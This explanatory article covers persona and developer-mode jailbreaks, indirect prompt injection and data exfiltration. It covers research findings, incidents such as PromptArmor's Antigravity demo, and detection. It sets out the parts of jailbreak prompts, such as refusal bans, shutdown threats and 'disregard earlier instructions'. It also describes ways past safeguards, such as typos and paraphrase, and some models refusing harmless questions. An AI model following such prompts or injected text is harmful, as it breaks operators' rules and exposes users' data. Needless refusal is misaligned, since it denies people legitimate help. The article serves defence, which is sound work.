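# Persona jailbreaks, prompt injection and data theft from language models: how they work and what detection can catch

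## What these attacks are and how they enter an application

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies use such models to build chatbots, search tools, and assistants that read mail and fill in calendars. Many of these applications can be attacked with ordinary sentences. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes an application's model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Either can lead to data exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. The stolen data is often personal data (PII, for personally identifiable information), which identifies a person or relates to an identifiable one.

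The name prompt injection dates from 2022. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised it, took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them.

### The path of one request

Suppose a building firm gives its staff an assistant for handling mail, and an employee asks it when the roofer's invoice is due.

1. The application begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Here it describes the assistant's job and lists the tools that the model may call, such as a mail search and a calendar.
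2. The application adds the employee's question and any earlier turns of the conversation.
3. It looks for documents that may help, perhaps the firm's payment policy, and pastes them in. Engineers call this step retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
4. Software cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the model one long sequence. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats.
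5. The continuation may be a tool call: a short structured text that names a function and its inputs, in this case a mail search for the roofer's name. The model itself runs nothing. The application's code performs the search and appends the messages it finds, and the model continues from there.
6. When the continuation is an answer, the application displays it to the employee and turns any markup in it into links or images.

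A language model that can call tools in this way is an agent. It may repeat the fifth step dozens of times before it answers.

By the end the sequence holds text from people who warrant very different levels of trust. The firm wrote the system prompt and the employee wrote the question, but the email came from the roofer, or from someone posing as the roofer, and anybody can write to that mailbox. Some programming interfaces accept these parts in separate fields, but the system then combines them. Willison (2024) observed that OpenAI's software joined the fields into a single token stream, with special tokens marking the boundaries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of the security holes in such applications to this shared channel for data and instructions. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, compares the flaw to the one behind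 SQL injection. Developers train models to give the marked parts different weight, which helps but is not reliable.

The harm an attack can do also depends on where the model's output goes. NIST points out that the output may fill part of a web page or become a command that runs with no human watching. An attack that causes a false tool call can forward a file, which goes beyond misleading one reader with a false sentence in a summary.

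### Safety training and refusal

Developers also build protection into the model itself. They first train it on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which leaves it able to produce harmful material. They then train it to refuse certain requests, using example answers that people wrote (supervised fine-tuning) and people's judgements of which answer is better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A refusal is therefore a learned pattern of response rather than a rule written in code. The model largely keeps its earlier abilities, and a suitable wording can make it more likely to comply than to refuse.

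Safety training also covers only what the developer judged harmful in general, such as instructions for making a weapon. It does not cover the building firm's rule that invoices must never leave the company, so the firm has to put that rule in the system prompt or, better, in the code around the model.

### Who attacks, who is harmed, and whose rule breaks

| Attack | Who attacks | Who usually bears the harm | Which rule breaks |
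|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer and operator, and anyone whom the forbidden material helps to hurt | The developer's limits on what the model may produce |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator | The operator's instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who can write something that the model reads | The user | The rule that only the operator and user give instructions |
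| Data exfiltration | Anyone who can steer the model's answers or tool calls | The people or firm whom the data concern | The rule on who may see the data |

In a persona jailbreak, the attacker tells the model to play a character without rules. The best known is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". In a developer-mode prompt, the attacker claims that someone has switched the model into a special mode in which its rules are off. Attackers also use false claims of authority in direct injection. Willison noted that in May 2023 Marvin von Hagen posed as an OpenAI developer and got GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, to print its own system prompt, which included a rule against disclosing its rules. The attack broke a rule set by GitHub, but the answer contained none of the dangerous content that safety training addresses.

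Indirect prompt injection places the attacker's instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. SC Media, a security trade outlet, also lists document metadata and product reviews. The user asks for a summary without knowing that the material contains someone else's instructions. Exfiltration is an outcome that an attacker can reach through injection, a jailbreak, or means that don't involve language models, such as a stolen password.

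### Why Willison keeps jailbreaking and prompt injection apart

Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, objected to people using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, from maxime.sh, reproduces his definitions. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters in the model. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt from its developer, and he insists that the term applies only when the two are joined. Typing a persona prompt into a model with no operator instructions is therefore only jailbreaking.

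Willison (2025) gives a practical reason in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a post on agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He describes developers who think "prompt injection" means a user coaxing a chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm. They conclude that any embarrassment falls on the model's vendor and ignore the problem, even though their own application may be vulnerable to a stranger's email that instructs the model to forward the user's password resets.

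The standard lists classify these attacks differently. OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes rankings of software risks, puts prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Direct prompt injection, as OWASP defines it, includes cases where a user triggers unexpected behaviour by accident. NIST's 2025 edition has a wider class, direct prompting attacks, for all attacks that the system's main user makes through prompts. This class includes jailbreaks and direct prompt injection, in which the user's instructions follow more trusted ones such as the system prompt. Indirect injection has its own section because a third party carries it out.

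Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, criticised the previous edition for misclassifying jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The newer arrangement is closer to his, but NIST's wording is still inconsistent. Its advice on defences uses "direct prompt injection" for attacks that are jailbreaks by its own definitions.

Some attacks count as both jailbreaking and prompt injection under any classification. When a pupil pastes a persona prompt into a school's tutoring application, it is a jailbreak because it attacks the developer's limits, and a prompt injection because the application joins the pupil's text to the school's instructions. Blue41's *Prompt Injection 101*, a page hosted at the Belgian university KU Leuven, makes a sensible distinction: jailbreaking is a goal, and prompt injection is a method that can serve that goal or others, such as phishing or stealing confidential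 data. The distinction matters to buyers because, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, product pages promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. Pillar sells security products itself, but anyone can check its complaint by asking a vendor whether its test set contained jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents, or both.

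### What makes an attack semantic

A semantic attack is written in fluent language and works through its meaning. A token-level attack adds a machine-optimised string, often unreadable, to a prompt. The best-known token-level method, GCG, appeared in July 2023. It uses the gradients of an open model, the same quantities that guide training, to search for a string that makes the model likely to comply. Willison (2023) reported in *27th July 2023* that one of the published strings worked on ChatGPT when he tried it.

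Gibberish strings like these have high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, token by token, according to a language model. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites measurements in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, and a finding that changing a tenth of the characters reduced GCG's success to below 1%. The paper defines a semantic jailbreak, by contrast, as a fluent prompt with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text and no compact run of tokens whose removal would stop the attack. A request written as a story meets this definition because the harmful content is the story itself. An attacker can also spread the request over several turns, each harmless on its own.

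The boundary between the two categories is not always clear. Pratap and colleagues class PAIR as a token-level attack, although it uses a second language model to write fluent arguments meant to persuade the target model to comply. The perplexity figure applies only to GCG.

Both attacks differ from ordinary software flaws. A program with an SQL injection hole runs input as code, and a programmer can close the hole by keeping the two apart. In a semantic attack, every component works as designed. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* mentions experts who compare prompt injection to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access, because it needs only plain language and no malicious code.

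A jailbreak prompt can look exactly like a legitimate request. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal, meaning that it did not bypass the model's safeguards in general. Willison (2026) also quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who said it was not a bypass at all, because the prompts asked the model to fix bugs, explain the fixes and write tests, as defenders do every day. If she is right, nobody could have distinguished an attacker from a maintainer by the text of those prompts.

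Real incidents often combine these kinds of attack. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A web page presented as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. The instructions led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser. The Writer.com case of 2023, also in Willison's notes, combined a hidden instruction with a conventional web weakness. The site's rules on where images could load from allowed a public hosting service, so an image address could carry text from private documents to the attacker.

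Other cases only look like injection. In August, Willison (2026) described the compromise of a coding agent, then accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed an instruction from the malicious website. He reclassified it as a "confused environment attack". A detector that searches for planted instructions would have found none.

### The defender's tasks, in order

Three small applications show how much the risks vary. Only pupils can write to the school's tutor, and it has no tools, so its main risk is a persona jailbreak. A screening tool ranks job applications, and an applicant can hide an instruction in white type on a white page that tells the model to put that applicant first. The building firm's mail assistant reads strangers' messages, can see private ones, and can send mail, so an indirect injection can lead to exfiltration.

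The work starts with a list of who can put text into the sequence, what data the model can reach, and how anything can leave. NIST distinguishes query access, the ability to send prompts, from resource control, the ability to alter what the model will read. A detector must therefore inspect the messages of pupils, who have query access, and the uploaded files of job applicants, who have resource control.

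It makes sense to choose detectors only after that. Some flag text by its wording or by statistics such as perplexity. Others are guard models, which are separate models that label prompts or answers as allowed or not. The defender then tests the detectors on attacks, on harmless traffic from the application, and against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response.

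The next task is to restrict what the model can do, regardless of the test results. NIST advises deployers to assume that a model may leak any sensitive data it can access and take any harmful action it is able to take. For the mail assistant, this could mean having a person approve every message to an outside address. The last task is to prepare for attacks that succeed anyway, by logging what the model read and did and giving someone the authority to switch the tool off.

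### Three measures, with ten prompts

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

Suppose the school tests its tutor with ten prompts, four of them persona jailbreaks and six harmless. Without a detector, the model complies with two of the four jailbreaks, so the ASR is 50%. The school then adds a detector that blocks whatever it flags. It flags three of the four jailbreaks, a recall of 75%. It also flags one of the six harmless prompts, from a pupil who wants the tutor to play Napoleon for a history lesson, so the false-positive rate is about 17%.

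Recall alone does not determine the new ASR, which falls to zero if the model refuses the missed jailbreak and is 25% if it complies. The test also does not predict what share of alarms will be false in use, because attacks make up 40% of the test but usually a far smaller share of live traffic.

An ASR also needs a definition of an attempt. The same prompt can fail once and work the next time, since models usually pick each token partly at random. If each try has a 5% chance of success and tries are independent, an attacker who makes ten tries has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

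## Recognising persona and developer-mode jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began trading jailbreak prompts on Reddit and Discord. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025), a paper on automated jailbreaks, cites a 2022 Reddit post titled "DAN is my new friend", so the DAN persona appeared within about a month of ChatGPT's release.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked the spread of such prompts for a year. They first saw DAN on 8 January 2023, in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts, and about a month later variants began to appear in other forums and on Discord. The first developer-mode prompt in their data dates from 8 February. The last prompt in the DAN group dates from 11 October 2023 and the last in the developer-mode group from 15 November. The researchers suspect that repeated patches by OpenAI and other vendors ended the DAN group.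 DAN prompts averaged 426 tokens, while developer-mode prompts averaged 934 because they combined more techniques.

### The parts of a persona prompt

A typical DAN prompt is several hundred words long and often contains no harmful question until the user adds one at the end or in the next message. A reviewer who searches for dangerous subject matter may therefore find nothing, and has to check what each part of the prompt tells the model to do.

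A persona jailbreak prompt names a character, often with an acronym that it spells out, and tells the model to answer as that character. It says several times, in different words, that the character has escaped the developer's rules. It also gives the character abilities the model may lack, such as browsing the internet or predicting the future, and tells it to invent an answer when it has none. Operators should therefore expect a successful persona jailbreak to produce made-up facts as well as forbidden ones.

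Some versions add a scoring system in which the character starts with a set number of points, loses some for declining a question and earns some for answering. The points exist only in the text, and losing them has no consequences for the model. They can still affect its output because the model continues whatever text it receives, and under these rules refusing counts against the character. Developer-mode prompts often threaten permanent shutdown instead.

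Users tell the model to stay in character because they expect it to refuse at some point. They set a cue phrase in advance and promise to use it whenever the model drops the persona. The attack therefore spans several messages, and it appears in a log as a refusal, a few words reminding the model of its role, and then an answer. The reminder would give little signal to a detector that reads one message at a time.

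A developer-mode prompt falsely claims that the model's maker built a mode for internal testing, with the content rules off, and tells the model to behave as if in that mode. The prompt may include a short history of the mode, and it says the model doesn't know about the mode because of its training cutoff. Many of these prompts also tell the model to disregard all earlier instructions, including the operator's. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, describe the related techniques of telling the model that someone has already jailbroken it and writing in capital letters to imitate a command. An operator can easily check a claim about developer mode, because a real test mode would be a setting in the operator's or vendor's software, which a user's message cannot turn on.

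The ban on refusals forbids the model to apologise, add warnings or mention its developer's policy. Some prompts list individual words the model must avoid, chosen because refusals usually contain them.

A paired-answer prompt asks for two replies to every question, one from the ordinary assistant and one from the character, each under a fixed label. The model can refuse in the ordinary reply, but the second label still calls for another answer. Shen and colleagues found a variant in which the second character must always contradict the first. When the attack works, the labels appear in the model's output, so an operator can search stored answers for them even if the input check missed the prompt.

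| Part | What a reviewer can look for | Harmless text that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Character without rules | An invented name, with repeated statements that no policy applies to it | A novelist's villain, or a pupil's Napoleon |
| Scoring system | Points or lives that the model loses by declining | A quiz that scores the pupil |
| Staying in character | A cue phrase set in advance, and short reminders after a refusal | Language practice in which the tutor plays a waiter |
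| Special mode | A user's claim of developer, administrator or test access | A question about the developer mode on a phone |
| Ban on refusals | Lists of forbidden apologies, warnings or words | A request for a short answer without caveats |
| Paired answers | Two labelled replies, one ordinary and one unrestricted | A request for the arguments on both sides |

One of these signs alone proves little, but several together are hard to explain innocently. Another clue is how much the prompt describes the character. Someone who wants the model to play Napoleon for a history lesson describes Napoleon, whereas a persona jailbreak contains little about the character except that it never refuses.

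A persona's name is an unreliable way to recognise a persona jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues print one prompt from the collection they used in 2026. It is a story about stranded survivors, including experts who will answer any question and a character who isn't bound by the law. The story gives a reason to leave out warnings and sets a fixed format for the replies. The prompt contains neither DAN nor a special mode, so a blocklist of famous names would miss it, but a reviewer who knows the usual parts of these jailbreaks would recognise most of them.

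### A year of shared prompts

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public data sets. Of these, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks, identified mostly by tags that the platforms' users had given them. As a check, three people independently labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 means complete agreement.

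Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising prompts for more than 100 days, and the most persistent one posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. Most jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but from September more than three quarters came from websites that collect prompts.

Shen and colleagues compared every pair of the 1,405 prompts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. They linked pairs above a similarity threshold into a network and ran a clustering algorithm on it, which produced 131 groups that they call communities. The "Basic" community holds the original DAN and its close variants, and the "Advanced" community holds the developer-mode prompts. Because the method compares spelling, a DAN prompt that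 someone rewrote from scratch would end up in a different group, so there are probably fewer than 131 distinct ideas.

About 91% of the communities had fewer than nine prompts, and these communities lasted 42 days on average. The eleven larger ones lasted 208 days and spread across seven sources. One of them, "Anarchy", took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post the prompts in public because they feared detection. A defender who built a blocklist from public collections would have been months behind these users.

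### How much the prompts added

Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts, five from each of the eleven large communities. They chose 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, such as fraud and hate speech, and had GPT-4 write 30 questions about each. They put every question to each of six models five times with every prompt, which makes 107,250 samples per model. An attempt counted as a success if the reply answered the question. ChatGLM, one of the six models, judged the replies, and its judgements matched human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400.

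| Model | ASR with no jailbreak prompt | Average ASR of the 55 prompts | ASR of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The average prompt added 27.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5, where the rate was already 41% without any attack. The high starting point comes from the choice of questions. OpenAI's policy forbade some services that its models had evidently not learned to refuse, such as tailored legal advice without a qualified reviewer. One of the test questions asks how to arrange a will to reduce inheritance tax. With no jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 78% of the legal questions and 97% of those on political lobbying, so the jailbreak prompts had little refusal to overcome on these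 topics.

The average therefore combines two very different results. GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 15% of the plain questions in each of six scenarios: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violation. Averaged over those six, the jailbreak prompts raised the ASR from about 9% to about 60%. For fraud alone, it rose from 0.7% to 63.2%. Over the other seven scenarios, the average ASR rose only from 69% to 76%, and it fell for political lobbying, legal opinion and financial advice. Some prompts caused refusals. One from a sexual role-play group led GPT-3.5 to decline an ordinary request for campaign emails, on the ground that its character had another purpose.

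An ASR in a vendor's brochure is hard to interpret without the rate on the same questions with no attack. Dolly's ASR was 87%, but the persona prompts accounted for only 1.3 points of that, because the model refused few of the questions even without them.

The average ASR across prompts also understates what an attacker can do, since an attacker will pick a good prompt. On GPT-3.5, 15 of the 55 prompts had an ASR above 95%, and 37 were above 80%. Popularity did not reliably predict strength. Shen and colleagues also drew 129 prompts at random from the smaller communities, and these averaged 64.4%, with 16 above 95%. Prompt length correlated only weakly with ASR (0.156), and the correlation was not statistically significant.

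The answers also differed in tone. Google's Perspective tool rated over 22% of answers as toxic in the "Toxic" community, whose prompts demand swearing in every sentence, compared with 0.01% in the DAN community. A filter for abusive language would have let through nearly every DAN answer, including the harmful ones.

### The safeguard of November 2023

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average attack success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the 6 November version. Without a jailbreak prompt, each version answered about 41% of the questions, so OpenAI had evidently changed how the model handled the prompts and not how it handled the questions. The November version also refused to say what 1 + 1 is when Shen and colleagues asked using jailbreak prompts that no longer worked. They inferred that OpenAI had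 added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves.

The safeguard was easy to get around. The best of the 55 prompts still had an attack success rate of 47.7% on the November version. Adding random typos to a tenth of its words raised this to 85.7%, and automatically paraphrasing it or translating it into another language and back raised it to 60–71%. On average, an attacker needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's rate. Three prompts from the small communities worked more than 80% of the time without rewording. The safeguard apparently depended on close resemblance to known texts, which stops people who copy and paste, the majority of those sharing prompts in 2023.

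External filters helped less. Shen and colleagues added three of them to the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which checks the model's answer against categories such as violence and hate, lowered the average ASR by 9.1 points. The OpenChatKit moderation model, which reads both question and answer, lowered it by 3.0 points, and the jailbreak check in Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails, which reads the question, lowered it by 1.9. Against the most effective prompts, the moderation endpoint lowered ASR by 43.1 points, while the other two still lowered it by only about 3 and 2. Shen and colleagues suggest that the filters recognised only the kinds of harm in their training data. The filters date from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to how well current guard models work.

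Shen and colleagues also turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and drew the embeddings as a two-dimensional map. Most of the jailbreaks lay next to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories, many of which ask ChatGPT to play a fictional character. The map shows that a detector that flags prompts for their similarity to known jailbreaks will also flag a lot of harmless fiction. Shen and colleagues concluded more broadly that detectors based on meaning would struggle to separate jailbreaks from these ordinary prompts, but the map doesn't establish this, because reducing 384 dimensions to two discards information that a trained classifier could use.

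### Why the prompts worked

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that a prompt can set a model's refusal training against its training to continue text and follow instructions, a conflict they call competing objectives. In their example, DAN, the detailed directions for playing the character draw on the training to follow instructions, and the required label before each answer draws on the training to continue text. In the text the model learned from, a line that opens with an eager character's name seldom continues with a refusal. Once the model has begun to answer, it is unlikely to change course abruptly.

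Wei and colleagues tested these ingredients separately on GPT-4, using 32 requests adapted from those OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the unmodified requests. It complied with 22% when the prompt told it to open with an enthusiastic sentence, and with 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting. It complied with 25% when the prompt listed rules against apologies and typical refusal words, and with none when those rules were reversed. Each request accounts for about three percentage points, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between the rules and their reversal is clear.

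The other proposed explanation is mismatched generalisation. Refusal training covers a much narrower range of text than the training before it, so a model may understand requests in unusual forms that it never learned to refuse. The main example is Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests in a Base64 attack, while the less capable GPT-3.5 complied with 3%, mostly because it could not read them.

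Persona prompts showed the opposite pattern in the same tests. AIM, a popular persona prompt of the time, worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 75% with GPT-4. A developer-mode prompt worked on 78% and 53%. Both failed every time against Claude v1.3, which dates from April 2023. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained this model to refuse harmful role-play. They write that all role-play attacks failed on it, although another developer-mode variant in their table worked 9% of the time.

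This training made Claude v1.3 refuse even a harmless control question when it came inside one of the role-play prompts, much as GPT-3.5 later refused to add 1 and 1. An operator who wants pupils to be able to talk to Napoleon should test for such refusals. Claude resisted personas, but training against that known form of attack left it open to others. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks that Wei and colleagues tried on it succeeded.

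A persona text called Evil Confidant failed on GPT-4 for all 32 requests when sent as a user message, but it worked on 53% of them when Wei and colleagues placed it in the system prompt. An application that copies a user's profile or "custom instructions" into the system prompt may give users the same advantage.

Both explanations are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude and describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls competing objectives and mismatched generalisation "a prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons safeguards fail as "insufficiently understood". Still, competing objectives explains the parts of a DAN prompt well. It also helps a reviewer examine an unfamiliar prompt by asking which instructions would make a refusal look like disobedience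 or a break in the text.

Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models and more data would not remove the conflict, because it comes from what the training rewards.

### Old persona prompts on current models

The strongest models of 2026 refuse the old jailbreak prompts almost every time. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. It gave two of them, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, every request in six fixed templates, including a DAN-style role-play. Opus 4.8 gave a harmful answer in 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17%) and Fable 5 in 17 (0.04%).

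Franco reports only combined results for the six templates, so the ASR for DAN alone is not known. There were six times as many attempts as requests, so even if every success had come from the DAN template, its ASR would have been about 1% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Franco also counted a success only when at least four of five judge models called the answer harmful, a stricter rule than the single automatic judge that Shen and colleagues used. Even with a generous allowance for that difference, these rates are far below those of 2023.

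Adaptive attacks did far better. In one method, TAP, an attacking model rewrites the prompt in response to the target's replies and pursues the most promising versions. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against the newer Fable 5.1. Persuasive rewording, which includes role-play, appeals to authority and hypothetical cases, was tried once per request, without feedback. It succeeded on 0.4% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference. Still, operators should not assume that an upgraded model is as resistant as the previous version.

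These figures fit Wei and colleagues' prediction fairly well. Developers have blocked the fixed texts almost completely, but newly worded prompts that set helpfulness against refusal still work sometimes.

A much smaller test supports the same conclusion. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker held five conversations with each of three models. It succeeded twice against Claude Opus 4.6 and once each against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Five conversations are too few to rank the models, since two successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 77%. The requests that worked on Opus 4.6 posed as graduate research and as a network stress test, and the research story also worked on Gemini. Neither involved a character without rules. A reviewer of traffic to a strong model should expect pretexts like these more often than successful DAN prompts.

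Jailbreaks may succeed less often on strong models, but those that succeed are more useful to the attacker. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured how much worse Claude models performed under 28 jailbreaks. On five benchmarks, the small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The researchers advise developers not to rely on a jailbreak making the model's answers worse.

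When an operator downloads a model and runs it locally, no hosting company monitors the traffic. As the baseline for their audit of six defences, Pratap and colleagues sent 100 single-message jailbreaks to six such open-weight models. The prompts came from more than 40 public sources and included many personas and fictional scenarios. Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56.

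So open weights do not by themselves mean weak refusals, and a larger model does not necessarily refuse more reliably. Granite 4.1 has 30 billion parameters, about twice as many as Phi-4, but it complied more than twice as often. An operator who has chosen a local model for its price or licence has to test it, and a collection of old persona prompts is an easy way to start. Anyone with a search engine can find these prompts and use them to jailbreak a model that fails the test.

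Passing single-message tests doesn't show that a model will resist harmful requests spread over several turns. Pratap and colleagues also split harmful requests over four turns, with a conversation monitor running, and all six models complied in some of the conversations. The share ranged from 5% for OLMo 3.1 to 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1, one of the four models with a perfect score on the single-message tests.

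## Recognising prompt injection

Prompt injection became public on 11 September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT's release, when Riley Goodside posted a series of experiments with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He asked it to translate a text into French, but the text was an English instruction to drop the translation and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model.

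A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name and explained why the trick was a security problem. Companies were building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a customer typed, so a customer could replace the company's instructions. On 15 September, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users got it to recite its instructions, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, under the name "command injection".

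In all these cases, the attacker typed the hostile text into the application. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against several models, including GPT-4 and Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model.

### Why the weakness persists

A model receives a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in it records who wrote which part. Even the special tokens that mark the start of a user's turn work only because the model has learned from examples what usually follows them. Training can make the model very likely to treat the roofer's email as material to summarise, but it cannot guarantee that the model will never obey an instruction in the email.

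Engineers cannot stop the email from influencing the output, because a summary has to depend on the email's words. Whether a sentence is information or an instruction also depends on what the user wants. "Send the signed copy to our new address" is information if the employee asked for a summary, but it is an instruction the assistant should follow if the employee asked it to do whatever the roofer needs.

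### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the customer's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value, whatever it contains. Willison hoped in 2022 that model vendors would offer a similar separation, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had both fields and that injection through the data field still worked. In April 2023, Willison added that the separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with the language model designs of the time.

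In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C argues in more detail against comparing the two attacks. He accepts that they look alike, because in both a system treats data as an instruction, as when a recruiter's model follows an instruction that a job applicant has hidden in a CV. But he considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. The fix for SQL injection enforces a database's separation between commands and values, but a language model has no such separation to enforce because it only predicts the next token.

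Parameterising a database query prevents any value passed as a parameter from running as a command, including inputs nobody has thought of yet. But a language model that has resisted a thousand prompt injections might still follow the next one.

David C suggests that developers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them. The mail assistant can read the firm's invoices and the roofer cannot, so an email that makes the assistant forward an invoice is a confused deputy attack. In ordinary software, a programmer can prevent this by checking whose authority is behind each request. David C argues that a language model cannot make that check reliably.

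SQL injection is still a useful guide to how prompt injection might develop. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites had databases and few had protected them. David C fears that companies will repeat this pattern as they add language models to most of their applications.

### Where injected text arrives

A reviewer needs to know who can write to each source the model reads. The reviewer then compares what a person sees in each source with the text the model receives.

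| Route | Who can write there | What a reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment or listing | Text that the application extracts but a browser does not display; instructions in page headers, code comments and metadata |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Hidden parts of formatted messages; attachments and quoted replies; sentences that address an assistant instead of the recipient |
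| Calendar entry | Anyone who can send an invitation | Whether the model reads invitations that the user has not accepted; instructions in the title, location and description |
| Shared document | Everyone with editing rights, or the author of an uploaded file | White or tiny text, comments, footnotes and document properties; recent edits by outsiders |
| Pre-filled link | Whoever made the link | Any text in the web address that would appear in the input box; whether the application sends it before the user presses a key |
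| Tool result | Whoever runs the tool or supplies its data | Fields that hold outsiders' free text; error messages; text that asks for a further tool call |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the model read before saving the entry | Entries that the user did not ask for; the source and date of each entry; directions for future conversations |

Pre-filled links make prompt injection harder to recognise because the text arrives in the user's own turn. Some chatbots accept a question as part of the web address, so when a person clicks a link written by someone else, the application trusts the question as if that person had typed it.

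A prompt injection that alters a model's stored memory can affect later conversations. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document could alter the long-term memory of Google's Gemini. The instructions took effect only after a later action by the user. Google rated the risk as low, partly because Gemini notifies users when it updates its memory. A reviewer who looks only at the conversation in which the model misbehaves may never see the document that caused it, so each memory entry should record its source.

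An email can contain text that a model reads but a person doesn't see. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney, August 2026) describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint. Gibney hid an instruction in a message's HTML, the markup that formats web pages and many emails, and passed the message to a summariser with no safeguards. The attack worked every time. The lack of safeguards made this the easiest case for an attacker, but a small firm could easily build a similar tool in an afternoon.

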